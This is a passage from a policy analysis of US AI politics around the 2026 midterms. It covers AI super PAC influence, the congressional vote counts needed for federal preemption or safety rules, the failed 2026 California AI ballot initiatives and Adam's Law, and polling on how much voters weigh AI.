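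Fairshake's reputation may also be inflated. Mueller (2025), in *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*, found that people or committees tied to AIPAC also spent money in 61 of the 65 congressional races Fairshake entered in 2024. A threat can work even if the group behind it gets too much credit for its wins, since legislators react to what they believe. The crypto votes suggest that such a threat can help a bill that has no strong opponents, but they give little reason to think it can overcome both another rich industry and a party's objection to the president's conduct.

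### What AI-backed politicians have done so far

Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center told Scripps News (2026) that Leading the Future's spending was "absolutely going to pay off once the new Congress takes office." That Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so no votes can test his prediction yet. The main evidence is its members' statements, which are mixed.

Byron Donalds, a Republican, is the industry's clearest disappointment. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for him in the race for governor of Florida, and that he ended up supporting state AI rules its funders oppose. Governors have reason to dislike federal preemption because it takes power from them. Donalds may also have judged that voters worried about AI mattered more to his future than one donor did.

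Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats the network supported most heavily, called after the election for "federal guardrails" and warned that AI "could also destroy our kids." This doesn't necessarily put him at odds with his backers, since Leading the Future says it wants a national framework too. He would differ from them if he voted for mandatory audits, or for letting states go further than Congress. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support from the network, stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness," which is close to the network's own language, though nobody has shown that the money changed his view.

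The same doubt applies to politicians backed by Public First. Valerie Foushee promised after her win to demand transparency from AI developers, but she was already co-chairing the House Democrats' AI commission when Public First supported her. Senator Marsha Blackburn led the effort to strip the moratorium on state AI laws from the 2025 budget bill months before Public First existed, so the group's ads for her rewarded something she had already done. Such rewards can encourage other politicians to do the same, but a donor that mostly backs proven allies can't claim credit for positions those allies already held.

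The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium almost two months before Leading the Future launched, so the vote isn't evidence about that group's influence. It does show how little senators' gratitude for crypto money affects their votes on AI. Andreessen Horowitz, a major donor to the crypto super PAC Fairshake, had supported the moratorium. The only senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis, wasn't on the ballot in 2024, so every senator Fairshake had helped that year voted to remove it. The count overstates the agreement among senators, because many Republicans abandoned the moratorium only after a compromise collapsed just before the vote.

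A vote in Congress on a bill that the two networks disagree about would be a better test. The votes of members with no record on AI would be the most informative, especially if researchers can compare members who got help with similar members who got none.

### Why blocking a bill is easier than passing one

A federal bill has to get through committees and both chambers, usually with 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and the president can then veto it. Opponents need to win at only one of these stages. They can often do so without a public vote, because a committee chair can block a bill by never scheduling it. In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Matt Sledge wrote of the AI networks' safe-seat spending that a few members who can stop regulation may be as useful as members who can pass laws.

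This helps whichever side likes the law as it stands. No federal statute requires frontier developers to publish safety plans or undergo audits, and none overrides the state laws that regulate them. AI safety supporters have to get a bill passed to win federal requirements, but they only have to block bills to keep the state laws from being overridden. The industry is in the opposite position. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, told CNBC in July that overriding state laws was "going to be the foundation of anything we do," but he couldn't get it through Congress.

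The new Congress makes the arithmetic fairly clear. If Democrats hold exactly 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, everyone votes and each party sticks together, the two sides would need these votes from the other party:

| Goal | From the other party in the House | From the other party in the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| federal safety rules, if the president signs | none | 4 Republicans |
| federal safety rules, over a veto | 31 Republicans | 11 Republicans |
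| preemption without new safety rules, if the president signs | 42 Democrats | 16 Democrats |

More than enough Democrats in both chambers voted for GENIUS to meet the last row's requirements, so preemption is still possible. But GENIUS gave Democrats some regulation to vote for. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs the AI commission with Foushee, told CNBC there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing." The 2025 moratorium was part of a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate. Republicans won't control either chamber from January, so they can't pass preemption that way for at least two years.

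Safety supporters can therefore probably protect state laws from an outright override with the allies they have now, but they are in a weak position to pass new federal rules. A federal audit requirement needs the votes of at least four Republican senators, or eleven if the president objects, and electing more Democrats who write AI bills won't supply them. After the midterms, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said, "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate." He is right about the number, though he has an interest in persuading his opponents to compromise.

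The industry can also get some of what it wants without Congress. After CLARITY failed, the Securities and Exchange Commission gave crypto firms a five-year exemption that allows limited trading in digital versions of stocks. AI companies have similar support in the executive branch, including from the Justice Department's task force against state AI laws. Safety supporters have no comparable alternative to Congress in Washington under this president. A later administration could reverse the industry's gains, though, because agency rules are easier to undo than statutes. A federal safety law would be as hard for the industry to repeal as it is for safety supporters to pass.

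## What can a California ballot initiative achieve?

Californians can pass a law through a ballot initiative by simple majority, even if the governor and every legislator oppose it. A children's advocacy group, OpenAI and two private citizens filed five initiatives on AI for the November 2026 election. None reached the ballot, but in September the governor signed a law that addresses many of the same issues as two of them.

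### From filing to vote

A proponent sends the text to the state attorney general with a $2,000 fee, which the state refunds if the measure qualifies within two years, according to Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021). The attorney general writes the official title and summary, and state finance officials estimate what the measure would cost. The proponent then has 180 days to collect signatures from registered voters.

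An initiative that changes ordinary law needs 546,651 signatures to qualify for the ballot, or 5 percent of the votes cast for governor in 2022. One that changes the state constitution needs 8 percent, or 874,641, according to the California Secretary of State's *Statewide Ballot Initiative Guide*.

Coverage of the measure that OpenAI and the children's group Common Sense Media backed together gave both figures. CalMatters reported that the measure would amend the constitution and needed 874,641 signatures. But the filed text, Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), amends the Business and Professions Code, which is ordinary law, so the lower figure applied. Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* confirms that the lower figure also applied to all the other AI measures.

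Counties check a random sample of the signatures and use it to project the number that are valid. The measure qualifies if that number exceeds 110 percent of the requirement and fails if it is below 95 percent. In between, officials check every signature. *Initiative*, a memo to county officials (Hackeling 2026), gives the cut-offs for the OpenAI measure as 601,317 and 519,319.

When an initiative campaign has collected a quarter of the signatures it needs (136,663 for an ordinary law), it must tell the state, and both houses of the legislature must hold hearings on the measure. The legislature can't amend the measure or keep it off the ballot.

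Campaigns legally have 180 days to collect signatures, but they may have less time if they want to make the next ballot. A measure must qualify at least 131 days before the election, which in 2026 meant June 25. The state advised campaigns that wanted the random sample to submit their signatures by April 17. Officials cleared the OpenAI measure on February 10, so on that schedule its campaign had 66 days to make the 2026 ballot, although it could legally collect signatures until August 10.

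Roughly one in 15 initiatives filed in California has become law. Californians have submitted 2,152 since the process began in 1911, according to *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025). About 19 percent reached the ballot, and 35 percent of those passed. A well-funded campaign has better odds, because filing is so cheap that the total includes many proposals whose proponents never seriously tried to collect signatures.

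### What it costs to qualify

Campaigns usually pay firms to collect signatures, and many of the signatures turn out to be invalid. If three-quarters are valid, a campaign that wants to pass on the random sample needs about 802,000 signatures for an ordinary law and 1.28 million for a constitutional amendment. The cost then depends on the price of each signature:

| Price per signature | Ordinary law | Constitutional amendment |
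|---|---|---|
| $5 | $4.0 million | $6.4 million |
| $10 | $8.0 million | $12.8 million |
| $15 | $12.0 million | $19.2 million |

The prices and the share of valid signatures are assumptions. Prices rise when several petitions compete for the same workers or a deadline is close, and the OpenAI measure faced both. OpenAI planned to spend at least $10 million, according to two unnamed people cited in a news report that MEXC, a crypto exchange, reposted. The sourcing is weak, but the figure is plausible.

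Winning the vote costs far more than getting a measure on the ballot. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart spent $200 million on Proposition 22 in 2020, CalMatters reports. Voters approved the measure, which exempted the companies from a state law that would have required them to treat their drivers as employees with full benefits. Under its terms, the legislature can amend it only by a seven-eighths vote.

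Public First said it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, so AI safety supporters could afford to qualify a measure for the ballot. Charities can legally help within their lobbying limits, and Anthropic's published terms for its gifts to Public First Action don't rule out initiatives. Supporters would still have to expect an industry campaign on the scale of the one for Proposition 22.

### Why proponents withdraw measures they could win

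Since 2014, proponents have been able to withdraw a measure even after it qualifies, up to 131 days before the election. They may not accept anything of value for withdrawing it, but they may withdraw it because the legislature has passed a bill they like. By December 2024, proponents had withdrawn 14 qualified measures, according to Ballotpedia's *List of California ballot initiatives that were withdrawn after signature verification*. They withdrew six of the 12 measures that qualified for the 2024 ballot.

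California's 2018 privacy act is the best-known example of a ballot initiative that pushed the legislature to act. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, spent about $3 million to qualify an initiative giving consumers control over their personal data. If it went to the ballot, tech companies faced an expensive campaign against a popular idea, and a law that legislators could not easily soften afterwards. In the last week of June, the legislature unanimously passed a similar bill, and Mactaggart withdrew his measure the day the governor signed it. As part of the compromise, he gave up most of consumers' right to sue, which the act limits to data breaches. Two years later, voters approved a stronger version that he had put on the ballot.

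Industries use the same threat. In 2018 beverage companies qualified a measure that would have made it harder for cities to raise any tax. They withdrew it after the legislature agreed to ban new local soda taxes until 2031.

A company that prefers the existing law can also respond to a threatening initiative by filing a weaker one. When two measures conflict, the one with more yes votes wins, so if 54 percent of voters approve the strict measure and 57 percent approve the weak one, only the weak one takes effect. Two similar measures may also confuse people into rejecting both, which would leave the existing law in place. Klaus and colleagues note that voters in doubt tend to vote no.

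Rival sponsors may both drop their measures before the election, as seems to have happened in 2026. One group qualified a measure limiting lawyers' fees in car accident cases. The proponent of another measure, which would have overridden it, had collected a quarter of the required signatures by February. The first group withdrew its measure on June 25, the last possible day, and the second measure failed in July.

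### How the child-safety measures merged

In October 2025 Governor Newsom signed a bill by Senator Steve Padilla that requires chatbot companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Hours later he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots, which simulate relationships, unless the companies could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't encourage self-harm or hold sexual conversations. Newsom promised to work on a new bill the following year, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

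On October 22, Common Sense Media filed an initiative with restrictions similar to those in AB 1064, which it had sponsored. On December 5, OpenAI filed a competing initiative that largely repeated the law Newsom had just signed. Critics called OpenAI's initiative a ploy to defeat stronger protections, and its overlap with existing law supports that view.

On January 9, 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint measure. Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the author, but the joint text was formally an amendment to a filing by the lawyer Thomas Hiltachk, apparently the one OpenAI submitted in December. The deal gave Common Sense several provisions OpenAI's first measure lacked, including age estimation, yearly independent audits and a ban on advertising targeted at children. Common Sense gave up its proposed bans on phones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable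 of sexual conversation, as well as its proposed right to sue.

Opponents objected most strongly to the loss of the right to sue. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* reports that the attorney general and financial penalties would replace private lawsuits. The filed text is slightly less restrictive. Families would have kept their right to sue under the 2025 law and could still have sued individually for actual harm under other state laws, but the text didn't protect class actions. Only the attorney general could have enforced the new duties, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if willful.

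LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that two California advocacy groups, CITED and Tech Oversight California, also criticized the definition of severe harm. The definition covers only significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. The groups were right that this would have narrowed the required risk assessments, because a company could have left out depression or anxiety. Their criticism applies less to the measure as a whole, which separately required reasonable steps against eating-disorder content and emotional manipulation.

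CITED's John Bennett also worried that the measure would be hard to amend. Legislators can change an ordinary statute by a simple majority, but they could have amended this measure only by a two-thirds vote in each house, and only to further its purposes. A narrow rule for a fast-moving technology could therefore have lasted for years. Bennett said advocates normally start with a very strong initiative and use it to bargain with the legislature. Common Sense had instead bargained with OpenAI and left out the groups it had been working with.

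By February 12, OpenAI had decided not to go ahead with the measure, according to a joint statement by Encode and the children's group Fairplay (2026). Officials had cleared it for signature gathering only two days earlier. The sponsors could still legally revive it, so in March more than two dozen organizations wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the measure completely and dissolve its ballot committee. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), which signed the letter, they wrote, "A company with this record does not get to write the rules." The sponsors never formally withdrew the measure, and it expired in August.

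### What did the initiative add to Adam's Law?

The new chatbot bill was Senator Steve Padilla's SB 1119. Its supporters named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to Padilla's office. Newsom signed it on September 10, with OpenAI's public support.

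| Issue | Common Sense's first initiative | Joint initiative with OpenAI | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| lawsuits by families | new monetary penalties for actual harm | none for the new duties | allowed over crisis referrals, notice to parents, default protections and harmful outputs |
| companion chatbots for minors | ban on those that pose an "unacceptable risk" | legal, with limits on manipulation | legal, with required measures against harmful outputs |
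| phones in schools | ban | no rule | no rule |
| later changes by the legislature | not compared | two-thirds vote | simple majority |

The law is clearly stronger than the joint initiative for families who want to sue. Common Sense's original plan was stricter about which chatbots children could use, but it would have had to win a statewide vote, probably against an OpenAI measure.

The initiatives changed OpenAI's position. In December it offered little more than existing law. Five weeks later, facing a contest with Common Sense, it had publicly accepted independent audits and age checks. It then couldn't easily oppose the same ideas in a bill, and its letter to Newsom about SB 1119 cited the January agreement. But OpenAI also had other reasons to compromise. According to the March letter, at least seven families had sued it over suicides or psychiatric hospitalizations linked to ChatGPT.

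There is less evidence that the initiatives influenced the legislature. Newsom had promised a new bill before Common Sense filed anything. The threat of a ballot vote had also weakened by the time SB 1119 had its Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on April 21. OpenAI had dropped its campaign in February, and the recommended date for submitting signatures had passed four days before the hearing. Legislators also restored the right to sue that the January deal had left out, which suggests they weren't simply enacting the deal to keep it off the ballot.

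Business groups may have found a bill easier to accept because the alternative was an initiative. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended it, but called it "an important step in the right direction" and contrasted it with the ballot proposals. The chamber still lobbied to weaken the bill, so the effect was small at best. The initiatives probably affected how hard OpenAI fought the law more than whether California passed one.

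Other companies also shaped the text. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic took part in the negotiations. Anthropic won an exemption because it doesn't allow users under 18. That is a reasonable ground for exemption from a children's law, depending on how well the company keeps minors out. However, Anthropic also campaigns for more scrutiny of companies like itself.

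AI safety supporters who want frontier audits should be careful about copying the child-safety campaign. Child safety is easier to explain to voters than catastrophic risk, yet Klaus and colleagues found no clear mandate even for that. In a 2025 survey, 46 percent of Californians were concerned about family members using AI for companionship and 43 percent were not. Trump's executive order against state AI laws also suggested leaving lawful child-safety rules to the states. A frontier AI initiative would have no such protection, and if Congress overrode state frontier laws, that would include laws passed by voters.

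### The measures aimed at AI companies themselves

Three of the initiatives went much further than the child-safety proposals. They would have required some AI developers to get a state body's approval before substantially expanding what their systems can do, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires.

Poornima Ramarao, the mother of Suchir Balaji, filed one of the initiatives. Balaji was a former OpenAI researcher who had publicly criticized the company before his death in 2024. An anonymous group called the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity sponsored her. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, and critics said its plan to turn its business into a for-profit company betrayed its purpose of benefiting humanity. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring after OpenAI agreed to place roughly a quarter of its assets in a nonprofit.

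Ramarao's first version would have reopened that settlement. It proposed a state board that could reverse nonprofit-to-for-profit conversions made since January 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*. The official summary of her amended version doesn't list that power. The board would instead have defined the companies' charitable duties, and the nonprofits controlling them would have had to appoint independent directors. The state estimated that the board could cost up to the low hundreds of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees and penalties on the companies.

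Alexander Oldham, from the San Francisco Bay Area, filed the other two on December 1, 2025. One would have created a commission to license AI companies and control expansions of their systems. The other would have applied to AI developers organized as nonprofits or public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a stated social purpose. It would have required them to give a separate commission their plans for serving the public, and to help workers displaced by AI.

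OpenAI looked into Oldham and found that his stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic and that his mother had invested with a friend, Guy Ravine, an entrepreneur who had lost a trademark case against OpenAI. The company asked California's campaign-finance watchdog, the Fair Political Practices Commission, to investigate Oldham's connections, and questioned whether Oldham was tied to Ramarao's sponsor.

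Oldham told Politico that he and his stepsister hadn't been close for 20 years, that he had met Ravine a few times a decade earlier, and that he had never heard of the coalition. He said he wrote the proposals himself, with help from chatbots, to raise awareness rather than run a serious campaign. He withdrew them in February "due to threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI," according to SFist. Anthropic said it opposed the measures and had nothing to do with them. It also objected to what it called a personal attack on its employee.

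OpenAI had a legitimate interest in knowing who was behind a measure that could have limited its growth, and a secret campaign by a competitor would have been worth exposing. But the only known links are family and social ties, and there is no evidence that Anthropic gave money or directions. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action are much better evidence of how it tries to influence politics. A complaint from a large company was probably frightening to a man with no campaign or lawyers, even if OpenAI only wanted to find out who was paying.

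The five measures ended as follows:

| Measure | Cleared for signatures | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense's child-safety measure | December 26, 2025 | failed July 7 |
| joint OpenAI and Common Sense measure | February 10, 2026 | failed August 21 |
| Ramarao's oversight board | February 4, 2026 | failed August 14 |
| Oldham's public benefit commission | February 4, 2026 | withdrawn February 26 |
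| Oldham's AI safety commission | February 5, 2026 | withdrawn February 26 |

Nobody seems to have come close to putting an AI law before California's voters in 2026. The California Secretary of State notes when a campaign reports collecting a quarter of the required signatures, and has no such note for any of the three initiatives that failed. Their failure dates also match the state's rule that a measure with no submitted signatures fails on the ninth business day after its deadline.

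### Could an AI measure reach the 2028 ballot?

California puts initiatives only on general election ballots, so the next opportunity is November 2028. On November 24, 2026, the state listed five petitions in circulation, and none would regulate AI. The closest was a proposed rewrite of the constitution that would, among many other things, give students AI tutors.

Someone may still try in 2028. The sponsors of the 2026 measures filed between October and December 2025, so a 2028 campaign might not appear until late 2027. Its measure would have to qualify by June 29, 2028, which is also the last day sponsors could withdraw it in exchange for a bill. Anyone planning to bargain would want to file earlier than the 2026 sponsors, who had too little time to make their threat credible.

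The signature requirement will also change, because the state recalculates it from the 2026 vote for governor. If about 12.5 million people voted for governor, as in 2018, an initiative for an ordinary law would need about 623,000 signatures, 14 percent more than in 2026.

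## Do voters decide on AI?

Most Americans want stricter rules on AI, but very few choose a candidate because of them. In October 2026, 66 percent wanted more regulation and 12 percent wanted less, according to *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. In an NBC News poll the same month, only 3 percent of voters called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

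Hearing a lot about an issue doesn't necessarily make people vote on it. In a June survey of 1,033 registered voters by Narrative Strategies (2026), 48 percent had recently heard a lot about AI, compared with 36 percent for health care costs. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1 percent of voters picked AI as the country's biggest issue and 4 percent picked health care.

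*The American Voter*, a 1960 study of presidential elections, argued that an issue can affect someone's vote only if she has an opinion on it, cares about it and thinks one party is closer to her view. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 percent of respondents to an October AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast, but few thought either party had an advantage in handling it. Voters who see no difference between the parties on AI can't use the issue to choose between them, even if they care about it.

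### Why polls give such different answers

Pollsters measure salience in several ways. The oldest is to ask people to name the most important problem in their own words, as Gallup has done since the 1930s. The answers show what comes to mind unprompted, but they leave out a person's worry about AI if that person worries slightly more about rent.

Reading out a list reminds people of issues they would not have thought of. In 1987, Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott reported that fewer than 3 percent of people named any of four uncommon problems when asked an open question. When the interviewer offered those four, about 60 percent chose one. Letting people pick several issues raises the numbers further. If everyone chose five issues at random from a list of 20, about 25 percent would choose each one.

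Other questions ask people to rate one issue at a time, without comparing it with others. Harbath reports in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81 percent of voters think it is essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Few people would call such a plan unimportant, so the figure is weak evidence of how they will vote.

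In a choice experiment, people choose between invented candidates whose party, experience and policies the researcher assigns at random. If candidates who support AI audits win 53 percent of these contests and candidates who oppose them win 47 percent, supporting audits rather than opposing them raises a candidate's chance of winning by six percentage points. Every participant sees where the candidates stand on AI, but most real voters never find out, so the result is closer to an upper limit on the effect in a real election.

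Poll answers also depend on the period the question covers. In a 2011 paper, David Yeager, Jon Krosnick and colleagues compared the usual question about the country's most important problem with one about the most serious problem the world will face if nobody acts to stop it. About 1 percent of respondents named global warming or the environment when asked the usual question, and about a quarter did when asked the other. Catastrophic AI risk also lies mostly in the future, so the usual question probably understates how many people worry about it. But that question may be the better guide to votes, because people tend to vote on problems they already have.

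### AI's ranking since 2023

Concern about AI was common well before pollsters treated it as a voting issue. In August 2023, the Pew Research Center found that 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In September 2024, Pew asked voters about ten issues in the presidential election, and AI wasn't one of them. After the November 2025 state elections, Fortune (2025) noted that no exit poll showed whether people had voted with data centers in mind.

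The best repeated measure therefore begins in December 2025. Navigator Research asks roughly 1,000 registered voters which issues "are most important for the President and Congress to focus on" and lets them choose five (*Navigator Update*, 2025). The table shows those results alongside results from other questions, including one from its *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts.

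| Date | Pollster | Question | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Navigator | five priorities | 7% |
| May 2026 | Navigator, competitive districts | one top priority | 1% |
| June 2026 | Echelon Insights | one biggest issue, from a list of 16 | 1% |
| August 2026 | Navigator | five priorities | 11% |
| September 2026 | Navigator | five priorities | 16% |
| October 2026 | Navigator | five priorities | 21% |
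| October 2026 | NBC News | one most important issue | 3% (AI data centers) |
| November 2026 | NBC News exit poll | how much it mattered to the vote | 56% crucial or major (data centers) |

Most of the variation comes from the type of question. But the rise from 7 to 21 percent is real, because Navigator asked the same question each time and the increases are too large to be chance in samples of this size. By October, AI had caught up with crime and taxes but was still far behind inflation and the cost of living, which 61 percent chose.

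Navigator's polls also show that AI can become more important to voters while their opinions of it improve. Between September and October, favorable views of AI rose from 42 to 46 percent and unfavorable views fell from 51 to 45 percent, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). Voters may want Congress to pay attention to AI without having turned against it.

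When pollsters asked open-ended questions about political priorities, the answers were mostly about money. In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters which issue they most wanted their congressional candidates to discuss, and economic issues led by a wide margin. In December 2025, AP-NORC (2025) asked 1,146 adults to name up to five problems for the government to work on, and they most often named the economy, immigration, personal finances and health care.

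After the election, Navigator asked 3,000 midterm voters which five issues had most affected their vote. AI wasn't among the six leading issues, which ranged from the cost of living, at 60 percent, to immigration, at 30 percent, according to Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026) in *The Receipts*. When asked what message they had meant to send with their vote, 27 percent called for change and 24 percent gave an answer opposing Trump.

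### What can an exit poll show?

Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 percent of voters in the NBC exit poll called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and 33 percent called them a major factor, which adds up to the 56 percent in the table. Lau and colleagues described the finding as covering AI and data centers, but Reason, like Nazzaro and Frazin, describes a question about data centers, so the result isn't good evidence that voters were thinking about frontier AI. NDTV Profit reports that, on a broader question in the same poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, but this doesn't show that anyone voted on that opinion.

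Exit polls have the advantage of surveying people who voted, whereas ordinary pollsters have to guess who will. Exit poll samples are also very large, which keeps chance errors small. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) gives results from about 79,500 respondents, although some questions have answers from only about half of them.

An exit poll can't show that an issue changed anyone's vote. Voters can call any number of issues crucial, and 74 percent said the Iran war was a crucial or major factor, according to Hot Air's *What the Exit Polls Say About Why Republicans Lost* (2026). People may also pick a candidate first and find reasons afterwards. In a 2012 book, the political scientist Gabriel Lenz used repeated surveys of the same people and found that voters often adopt the positions of politicians they already support.

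The 2026 results are a reason for caution about claims that data centers decide votes. Most Republicans in the CBS exit polls opposed having a data center in their community but still voted Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The pattern was similar a year earlier in New Jersey, where about six in ten voters called electricity costs a major problem and split roughly evenly between the candidates for governor (Good Morning America, 2025).

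There is some evidence on the other side. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, opponents of data centers preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48 to 25 percent. The link remained after controlling for party, ideology and demographics, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). However, these controls may miss other reasons for preferring Democrats, such as anger at Trump, who was praising data centers at the time.

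The advertising evidence is also unclear. Reason reports that Democrats who emphasized data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, and suggests this was because Republicans had taken the same position, so voters saw little difference between the candidates. Like party committees' spending, the ads may also have gone mostly to difficult races.

Voters acted on the issue most clearly in local ballot measures, opposing data centers in all but one or two of 41. A Republican could vote for a data center ban without giving up a Republican representative, so these results are strong evidence of voters' opinions but weak evidence of how they choose candidates.

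A small group can still decide a close race. If 3 percent of voters choose on AI alone, and all of them back the stricter candidate instead of splitting evenly, her share rises by 1.5 points and her margin by 3. A shift of that size would have changed few results in November, and it requires her opponent to take a visibly different position on AI.

### The people who care most

Political scientists call the people who care intensely about a particular issue its issue public. In 1990, Krosnick found that such people think about the issue more, hold steadier views on it, see bigger differences between candidates and give the issue more weight when they vote. Most people belong to only a few issue publics, so a question asking people to name the country's top problem will miss many of these groups.

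Researchers usually count an issue public by asking people how important the issue is to them. Surveys led by Krosnick found that the share of Americans who called global warming extremely important to them personally rose from about 9 percent in 1997 to 25 percent in 2020. An issue public can therefore grow large over two decades, though Congress passed no major climate law for most of that time.

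The 2026 polls give only a rough range for the share of people who care strongly about AI. NBC's 3 percent is probably too low, because it counts only people who put data centers above every other issue. Navigator's 21 percent is probably too high, because it includes people's fifth priorities, which they may not feel strongly about.

People in this group also want different things. Some fear for their jobs, and others object to a particular data center. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports that 28 percent of 1,330 people surveyed in February and March worried that AI could cost them their job or reduce their hours. That is about 40 percent of those who had jobs, since 30 percent weren't working. In the August survey, 28 percent of respondents gave environmental reasons for opposing data centers, and 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry.

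The number of people who care mainly about catastrophic risk is harder to find. In October, 44 percent of people in Navigator's poll put safety and security among their top two concerns about AI, but that answer covered scams and cyberattacks as well as AI threatening humanity.

### Why public attention fades

In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle." An event makes the public notice a problem that experts have known about for years. People are alarmed but confident that the government can solve it. They then learn what a solution would cost, become discouraged or bored, and lose interest. Attention usually settles above its original level, partly because the laws and agencies created in response survive.

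Downs thought the public loses interest in problems with three features: most people don't suffer from them, many people benefit from the arrangements that cause them, and they stop being dramatic. AI has some of these features. Few Americans live beside a data center, and 55 percent use AI at least once a week, according to *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau 2026). But new models keep producing new events, so AI is less likely than most problems to become boring.

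**Hacking incidents.** AI gained 14 points in Navigator's polls, 10 of them between August and October, in a year of AI-enabled hacks. Opposition to data centers had risen earlier, from 49 percent in Annenberg's first poll to 61 percent in the summer, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. This is weak evidence that something besides data centers caused the late jump. The cause could be the hacks, but it could also be the campaign itself. Political ads mentioning data centers increased from 62 in June to about 164 in August, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026).

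Electricity bills arrive every month, so they can keep an issue on voters' minds even when it isn't in the news. A June poll found that 77 percent of Americans worried that data centers would raise electricity costs, MPR News reports. But in Navigator's May poll of competitive districts, only 16 percent put utilities among their two biggest cost problems, compared with 44 percent for groceries and 42 percent for gasoline. States could also remove much of voters' anger by making data centers pay for their own power.

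Fear of losing jobs to AI could outlast voters' other worries about it, because layoffs would personally hurt people who now use AI happily. If the layoffs don't come, or voters blame them on the wider economy, the fear may never affect many votes.

### Will AI still matter in 2028?

The new state governments give AI a good chance of staying in the news. Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026), and voters will expect them to act. Another serious incident would make continued coverage more likely, especially during the presidential primaries. Politicians have also changed their view of how much voters care about AI. In April, only 6 percent of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues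 (Punchbowl News, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026).

On the other hand, campaign ads have stopped, and prices will probably still matter more than AI to most voters. If both parties promise to limit data centers, voters will have less reason to choose between them on that issue. Congress could also pass a modest law that makes the problem look solved. Views of AI were already improving in October, when AI was near its peak as a political issue.

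The likeliest outcome is somewhere between these cases: AI remains well above its 2024 level, jumps after incidents and rarely decides a vote for president. Several measurements before 2028 could show whether this is wrong:

- Navigator could repeat its five-priorities question in the fall of 2027, when there will be few campaign ads. A result near 20 percent would mean that attention hadn't depended on the midterms, while a fall to 10 percent would fit Downs's cycle.
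- Pollsters could ask how important AI is to people personally, using the same words each time, and ask separately about data centers, jobs and loss of human control.
- Gallup's open-ended question would show whether people think of AI without a prompt. Even 5 percent, month after month, would be a large change.
- Researchers could interview the same voters before and after the 2028 primaries. If people who cared about AI in 2027 move toward candidates with stricter policies, and similar voters who cared less do not, that would be much better evidence than an exit poll.

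## Which AI message works in a campaign?

Candidates who want stricter AI rules can campaign on catastrophic risk, harm to children, lost jobs, or data centers and their electricity costs. Each message appeals to different groups and leads to different laws:

| Message | Who uses it | Laws it leads to most directly |
|---|---|---|
| catastrophic risk | the campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI; Alex Bores | safety audits, incident reports, power to stop a dangerous model |
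| harm to children | Common Sense Media; Senator-elect Annie Andrews; some conservative family groups | age checks, limits on chatbots, a right to sue |
| lost jobs | Democratic strategists; some Republicans, such as Senator Josh Hawley | retraining, income support, taxes on AI companies |
| data centers | candidates for governor and Congress in both parties | construction bans, charging companies for their power, fewer tax breaks |

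A message can persuade people to change how they vote, or mobilize them to sign a petition, donate or attend a meeting. Some messages do one much better than the other. Most tests comparing AI messages come from groups with a stake in the results.

### Which message changes votes?

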